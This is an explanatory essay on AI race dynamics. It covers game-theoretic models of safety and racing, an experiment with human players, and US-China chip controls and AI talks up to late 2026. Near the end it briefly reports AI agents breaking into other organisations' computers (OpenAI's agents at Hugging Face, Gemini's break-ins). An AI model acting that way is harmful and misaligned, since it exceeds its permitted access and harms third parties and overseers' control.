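Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), studied races in which luck affects how soon each firm completes its next step. They found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap between them closes. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is 100 and that a firm's expected gain, after subtracting what it still has to spend, is 3 if it is one step behind, 15 if level, 60 if one step ahead and 95 if two steps ahead. A level firm expects to gain little because both firms will have to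 spend heavily. Completing a step adds 45 to the expected gain of a level firm, 35 to that of a firm one step ahead, and only 12 to that of a firm one step behind.

These models fit AI only loosely. A patent race has one winner, but a company with the second-best AI system can still sell it, so it has less reason to give up. Even so, the models suggest that companies will work harder when the lead changes often, as it does now, than when one company is safely ahead. They leave out accidents, so they can't show whether the extra effort is dangerous.

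### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added the risk of an AI disaster in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

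A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster.

*Racing to the precipice* reports that the risk of disaster rises with more teams and more enmity and, more surprisingly, as teams learn more about each other. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more the follower could win by taking no precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the same change in knowledge raises the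 risk from zero to about 42 per cent.

When teams have no information about who is ahead, a team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes only slightly more likely to win. When both teams know that they are almost level, a slight cut is enough to win, so each keeps cutting further than the other until almost no precautions are left. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but in these examples that extra care doesn't make up for the safety lost in close races.

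This seems to contradict Axelrod's argument that cooperation needs quick detection, but each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains in restating the model. Teams cannot reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the result is more a warning about the final stage of a close race than a general argument for secrecy.

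### When profit-seeking companies would slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did.

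If the two executives meant what they said, the companies have a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers to stop if the other stops. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

In September, two months after *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when each situation arises. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both companies face a shared hazard, a yearly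 rate at which a disaster could permanently end their profits.

A company's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. The company discounts future profits at rate r.

If both companies start at the threshold and pace themselves to stay there, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without any danger, and their future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current annual profit. If both race and the hazard is flat, meaning it stays at λ however far above the threshold they go, profits grow at α − β a year and future profits are worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times current annual profit.

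Suppose α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3. Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5, and joint racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ). The last two columns of the table list the strategies that can last, meaning that neither company would gain by departing from them alone.

| Hazard a year | Both pace | Both race | If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 | If α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing | Only racing |
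| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Only pacing | Racing or pacing |

The values in the second and third columns compare two joint plans. Each company controls only its own speed, so these values alone do not establish an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs that establish one.

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra growth both companies get by racing together. It is 0.1 in both examples. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the companies prefer racing even to a perfectly reliable agreement to pace, so lasting restraint is impossible.

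The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a company loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is 0.15 in the first example and 0.3 in the second. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a company in the lead will hold back for a while even if its rival never does, so racing cannot be permanent. Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

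The two examples differ at a hazard of 0.2 because a rival's progress hurts a company more when β is 0.4. Companies that compete for the same customers can therefore stay stuck in a race that companies with more separate markets would leave.

The first row is in some ways the most worrying. A hazard of 0.05 means about a 5 per cent chance of disaster in a year and 39 per cent over ten years, yet both companies race because they stand to lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

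### Why the leader waits

In the model's pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until either its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. If the leader is at the threshold, it moves at speed g while its rival catches up. Once both are at the threshold, they continue at speed g.

Johnson's 1964 freeze would have preserved the American lead, but the leader in this model gives up its lead. It does so because a disaster would end its profits too, and because a rival that has caught up will also want to hold back. But if the technology is already far above the safety threshold, safety would take too long to catch up, so the leader keeps racing. A company is therefore more likely to pause if it considers doing so early.

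The waiting is wasted if the rival doesn't slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces until its rival draws level and then has to resume racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. A company that cared only about profit would refuse to try, but one that cared even slightly about safety for its own sake might accept that loss.

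Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and companies that could only race at a hazard of 0.05 can now sustain pacing. In this model, however, safety improves at the same speed whatever the companies spend on it, and both companies know exactly where the threshold is and how large the hazard is. Real companies disagree about the threshold and the hazard, and a company that thinks the hazard is 0.05 has no reason to join a slowdown proposed by one that thinks it is 0.2.

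### Hidden progress and doubts about the rival

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so their rivals see only older work. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. A company that stops pacing can race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. It gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too.

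With α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and the other values unchanged, companies can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.2 if the delay is no more than about 2.9 years. At a hazard of 0.15 the limit falls to about 1.3 years, and at 0.11 to three months. Secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a small lead then makes cheating worthwhile. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing whatever the delay.

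Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting independent evaluators track their internal progress, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. In Armstrong's model, the same evaluators might make things worse by revealing how close the race is. The companies therefore need a way to respond to what the evaluators find, or the information could make them hurry.

Even when companies can respond, more transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, both stop before another step becomes too risky to justify. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster. If it travels faster, they eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so the technology advances somewhat too far.

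Companies may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh study this fear in a setting where both companies would already prefer to stop together. With little trust, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, and with a lot of trust two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first prevent an early stop, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is safe. An evaluator who reports every few months could therefore do less good than one who reports within days, and might even discourage a company from stopping first.

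### If only one laboratory slows down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about restraint by a single company. In his model, each of three laboratories devotes a constant share of its computing power to making AI more capable, a fixed 5 per cent to safety, and the rest to serving customers. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

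The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of computing power going into capability research, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not estimates of the actual risk. He then set how much the laboratories value finishing early so that they would choose to race at full speed. The model therefore assumes that laboratories race this hard, and is useful for exploring what might stop them.

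The table gives the results when one laboratory cuts its research share and the other two choose their best response.

| One laboratory's research share | Rivals' share in response | Risk if only one cuts | Risk if all three make the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no cut) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the share that would give the three laboratories the highest combined value. It would lengthen the race to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts this share, risk falls by only 27 per cent as much as it would under a common rule. Its rivals slow down a little because each now has only one serious competitor for the prize, but they still have a strong reason to beat each other. In Gan's baseline, a very small cut by one laboratory produces no response from its rivals.

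Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can offer to slow down if the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. This means the rivals' slowdown is not reciprocal restraint. Gan acknowledges that strategies which change over time could alter the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is possible because rivals can respond to each other. Gan's figures therefore apply better to a company that slows down unconditionally than to one that invites its rivals to follow and then watches what they do.

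The figures also depend heavily on the starting risk. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces that chance to 3.8 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, he can't get the model's laboratories to choose the 50 per cent share.

Gan also used the model to assess the White House accord. If the accord's audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the greater safety by racing harder and putting 75 per cent of their computing power into research.

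Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the race much more than revealing each laboratory's position, because it would remove any lead as well as reveal it. No laboratory could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

### 338 people in an imaginary AI race

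All these models assume that decision-makers calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, mostly young adults, after excluding those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or did not finish for other reasons.

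Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. They then saw each other's choices. The race lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

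Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. But the winner, or each player in a tie, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The payoffs made the unsafe option tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 27. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and could expect about 103.

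Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices in the game. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

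The clearest of the other patterns was that players tended to copy their rival. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the model the researchers had registered in advance, though, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Players who were behind also took more risk, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was significant in only some of the regressions, and it applied mainly to players who had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

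Neither pattern proves that a rival's choice or a player's position caused what came next, because each choice depended on everything that had happened in the race so far. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as causal. The same problem arises when two countries arm at the same time, although in the experiment the researchers knew exactly what each player had seen.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a larger penalty will make competitors more careful. The researchers compared four simple strategies and calculated that tit-for-tat should win out at a maximum risk of 90 per cent but not at 60 per cent, yet real players didn't become safer at the higher risk. If company executives are like these players, a warning that the risk is higher than they thought may change their behaviour less than seeing a rival act carefully.

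But executives may not be like the players. A player had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, while a company has boards, engineers and lawyers who can slow a decision down, and a government can take years over one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same game, describes the models' strategies as extreme, so the results may depend a good deal on who is playing.

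The game also left out much of what makes AI races dangerous. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Players couldn't negotiate, and they saw each other's choices immediately, so nobody could cheat in secret. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. To learn whether talks can slow a race, researchers would need to let some pairs make promises and inspect each other while other pairs could do neither.

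## The United States and China: chip controls, catching up and talks

Unlike the players in that experiment, who could not negotiate or inspect each other, American and Chinese officials can at least negotiate. They have discussed AI at six meetings since 2023. Over the same period, the United States has repeatedly tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can use, and China has spent heavily on making its own. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they talked about cooperating on AI, and a new American restriction took effect the same day.

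### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used a test from the scholar Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for comparable rivals whose competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals but thought that spending on military AI did not meet the test. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

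That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a share and not a growth rate. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research to $10 billion the next year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 per cent. A test based on total spending will therefore miss a race in any technology that is still cheap.

Military budgets have also become harder to call normal since 2021. The Trump administration asked for $1.01 trillion for the 2026 financial year, about 13 per cent more than in 2025, or roughly 10 per cent more after inflation. In January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion for 2027. China's announced defence budget grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2026, with very little inflation. American growth has therefore reached Wallace's threshold, but Chinese growth has not, and Wallace required both countries to reach it. China's steady rate shows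 no sign of a reaction to any particular American move. Much of the American increase was for ships and missile defence. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, only about 1.3 per cent of the total.

Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. That is still true, but a model that can break into a power company's network has military value even if no defence ministry paid for it. American officials now treat commercial models as part of national defence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

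The competition therefore only partly fits Smith's definition, which requires rivals to acquire military capability. It fits the broader definition if each country is building faster because of the other. Scharre preferred to call it a security dilemma, and he thought the belief in a race was itself dangerous because it could lead armed forces to use AI before testing it properly. He cited the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, as an example of pressure to cut testing. To stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

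### Is the Chinese government racing towards general AI?

The leading American AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Many people in Washington believe that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage, because it could improve itself. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI first.

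China's published policy puts less emphasis on AGI. A Los Angeles Times article from May 2026 describes a state strategy of building AI into particular industries. It quotes Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, as saying that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races". The Chinese cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion. The Chinese government could have made up much of that difference if it had been determined to reach AGI first.

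Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for more attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive presented a plan for superhuman AI in September 2025. These are companies' ambitions, but the government has let the companies pursue them.

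Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China is behind by choice. He told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain about a lack of computing power and that some say they may never catch up. If he is right, the focus on applications is partly a response to the chip shortage, and the government could change its priorities once it has more chips. Sheehan mentioned the suspicion that China is hiding an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere". Such a programme would need large numbers of the chips that Chinese companies say they lack, so a large one would be hard to run without anyone noticing the shortage it caused elsewhere.

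On the public evidence, the Chinese government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, and some Chinese companies also want AGI. American leaders are much more open about racing. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.

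### Chip controls and China's response

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The department said it wanted to stop China from using the chips to modernise its armed forces. The government was acting on a forecast rather than responding to any single Chinese advance. The month before, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

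The first rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, soon produced versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the department replaced link speed as a criterion with a chip's computing power relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The department also required licences for shipments to many more countries, because chips were reaching China through them.

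Chinese policy since then is a mixture of old plans and new responses:

| Chinese policy | What came before it | Was it a response? |
|---|---|---|
| State chip funds of 139 billion yuan (2014) and 204 billion yuan (2019) | In 2019, American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei | The 2014 fund was not; the 2019 fund may have been in part |
| Plan of July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Victories by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over top Go players | Not to chip controls, which came five years later |
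| Third state chip fund, 344 billion yuan, May 2024 | American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Probably in size, less clearly in timing |
| Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December 2024 | New American chip controls on 2 December | Yes |
| Broad licensing of rare-earth exports, October 2025 | American rule of late September extending export bans to subsidiaries | Very likely |

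The three chip funds came five years apart, so the government might have created the third in 2024 whatever the United States did. But the third was about as large as the first two together, which is easier to explain if officials had concluded that they could no longer rely on American suppliers. The minerals ban is the clearest reaction to the American controls because it came a day after them, although China had prepared for it by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023.

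The controls probably affected Chinese companies more than the government. For years, officials had wanted China to make its own chips. Companies had little reason to use worse local chips while they could buy Nvidia's, but after 2022 they had to.

China did not return to American chips when the United States relaxed its controls. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then allowed it again. That December it agreed to license the much better H200. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build up its own industry. Harold Brown had complained of similar behavior by the Soviet Union, which he said kept building when the United States cut. But the United States had cut China off before, which gave China good reason to prepare for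 it to happen again. Its persistence is therefore consistent with both a plan of its own and a reaction to restrictions it expects.

### DeepSeek and the distillation accusations

The controls changed what the Chinese company DeepSeek built. Its parent, an investment fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before October 2022, so its interest in AI predated the controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which R1 is based, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, one of the chips with slower links. To compensate, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. The controls led them to find a more efficient design, though they might have looked for one anyway to save money.

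An American policy response to DeepSeek is harder to find. The Biden administration announced its broadest restriction, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 appeared. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May, after R1 had convinced many people that China was catching up, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the administration kept the older controls and warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law.

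American companies and officials have since complained more about distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In April a White House memo described "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese actors but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. The Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the allegations have no factual basis, according to *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

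If the accusations are right, American progress directly speeds up Chinese progress, because each new American model provides better outputs for Chinese companies to train on. Distillation helps a follower get close to the leader but is much less useful for overtaking, since a company can copy a model only once it has access to it. Distillation also gives American companies a reason besides safety to restrict access to their best models.

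### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said that ByteDance, which created TikTok, was among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies (ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*).

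The Commerce Department acted against this on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a company based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or almost 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. That is a little over a third of the cluster that DeepSeek said it used for V3 in 2024.

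Data centres can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. The rule can also apply to chips installed years ago if a data centre starts using them for a Chinese customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The department also introduced licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

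The rule was clearly a response to what Chinese companies were doing, but a slow one. American officials had known about the rentals for at least 18 months, having warned in May 2025 about data centres training models for Chinese companies. Domestic politics probably explains the timing better. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned four days earlier over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (China denies that she was one), and the Associated Press reported that the affair had led the government to look more closely at its chip controls. Lawyers had long expected a rule, though, so the scandal may only have brought it forward.

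### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap vary because they measure different things. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch used release dates to measure how long a Chinese model took to match each American score on its capability index. In October 2025 it had put the average lag for open models, which anyone can download, at about three months, but that figure included American open models such as Meta's.

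Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 measured the gap using people's preferences instead. On a website where users compare two anonymous answers, the best American model scored about 9 per cent higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024 and less than 2 per cent higher in February 2025. This method tends to show a smaller gap because most users ask questions that several models can answer well.

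All these figures compare publicly available models. American companies have held back some of their best models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American progress doubles in speed and China stays seven months behind, Chinese models will be twice as far behind in ability.

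The gap in chips seems to be larger than the gap in models. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", although he has an interest in claiming that the controls work. A country with much worse chips can have nearly equal models for a while by distilling other models, renting chips and designing more efficiently. But it will find it harder to run those models for hundreds of millions of users, which matters a lot to a government that wants AI throughout its economy.

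### The talks from Woodside to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What one side announced or proposed | What they were building or restricting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | | US had tightened chip controls in October |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing concrete | | China created its third chip fund |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | | New US chip controls and the Chinese minerals ban followed within three weeks |
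| Beijing, May 2026 | To set up a trade board | US officials had discussed an emergency channel for AI | US had made its distillation accusations in April and was moving against chip "loopholes" by early June |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | | US announced plans for an autonomous warfare command on 30 September |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To draft an action plan on "strategic stability" | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" | US data centre rule took effect; China threatened countermeasures |

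The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about losing control of AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Those controls helped to keep China behind the United States in AI.

The Lima agreement six months later was the first on AI between the two governments, but it was narrow. The White House said the presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983 came from a warning computer, and a human controlled the decision then too. Neither government was known to be planning to let AI launch missiles, so the agreement probably changed little about what either was building.

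Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, it changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. The model alarmed officials in both countries. The American government was reacting to an American advance, and its reaction led to diplomacy instead of more building.

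The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The leaders then agreed on the incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue about AI's "risks and benefits", which the American government called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

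### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The American account of the Shenzhen meeting comes mostly from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how compliance would be monitored. They also haven't said which actions count as major. An air force could have a human approve a list of targets, let AI do everything else, and still claim to comply.

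Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Rediff (2026)), which is compatible with Bessent's version but does not specifically mention weapons. In its statement on the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published a statement when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

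The two governments disagree most about whether the AI dialogue should cover chip controls. Bessent separates the two, describing the race to build better AI and the understanding about military decisions as very different matters, and saying of the race that "we must stay ahead." Yet his department, the Treasury, was involved in both. He leads the American side in the dialogue, and the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the data centre rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

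Chinese officials treat the controls as evidence of bad faith. Two days before the meeting, a foreign ministry spokesman called the new rule "typical economic coercion" that contradicted what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026)). China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a state newspaper editorial that supports the dialogue, complained that the United States was calling for cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but Xi announced none in Shenzhen. He had good reasons to wait, since he and Trump expected to meet again in December and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

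That truce is evidence that the two governments can bargain over technology controls. In October 2025 each suspended a recent measure that hurt the other. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and in exchange China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. But neither gave up anything it was building, and the United States has not offered to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese limits on AI.

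### Why a close follower may not want a deal

Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They have some reason to, given the history of arms control. Johnson's proposed missile freeze of 1964 and the American proposals on MIRVs would both have kept the Soviet Union behind, and a limit on AI today would keep China behind. Chinese officials are also less likely to accept a limit on safety grounds if they think the dangers come mainly from American efforts to build AGI.

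VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A country that expects to catch up in a year or two can hope for better terms later. McGuire also thought the modest results of the Washington summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

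Remler's evidence suggests instead that China may have reason to want a limit on both countries. If Chinese laboratories believe they may never catch up, such a limit would mainly restrain the United States. A wide gap would therefore make China more willing to agree and the United States less willing. American officials also worry about negotiating with a China that is far behind, because they think it has used its position as the weaker party to win concessions before, such as in the talks over joining the World Trade Organization. The two sides are most likely to agree on measures that don't affect who is ahead, which are the only ones they have agreed on so far.

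### The incident channel

The channel for reporting incidents is the most useful result so far, because it is new and neither government could have created it alone. It is meant to let either side quickly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent also expected the Shenzhen dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

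Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

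Under Chan's threshold, the governments would exchange few warnings, all of them important. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings, which would give both sides practice using the channel but also reveal more about their companies' weaknesses. Under either threshold, a government could share only what it knew, so a hotline between capitals would not have made Google disclose Gemini's break-ins any sooner.

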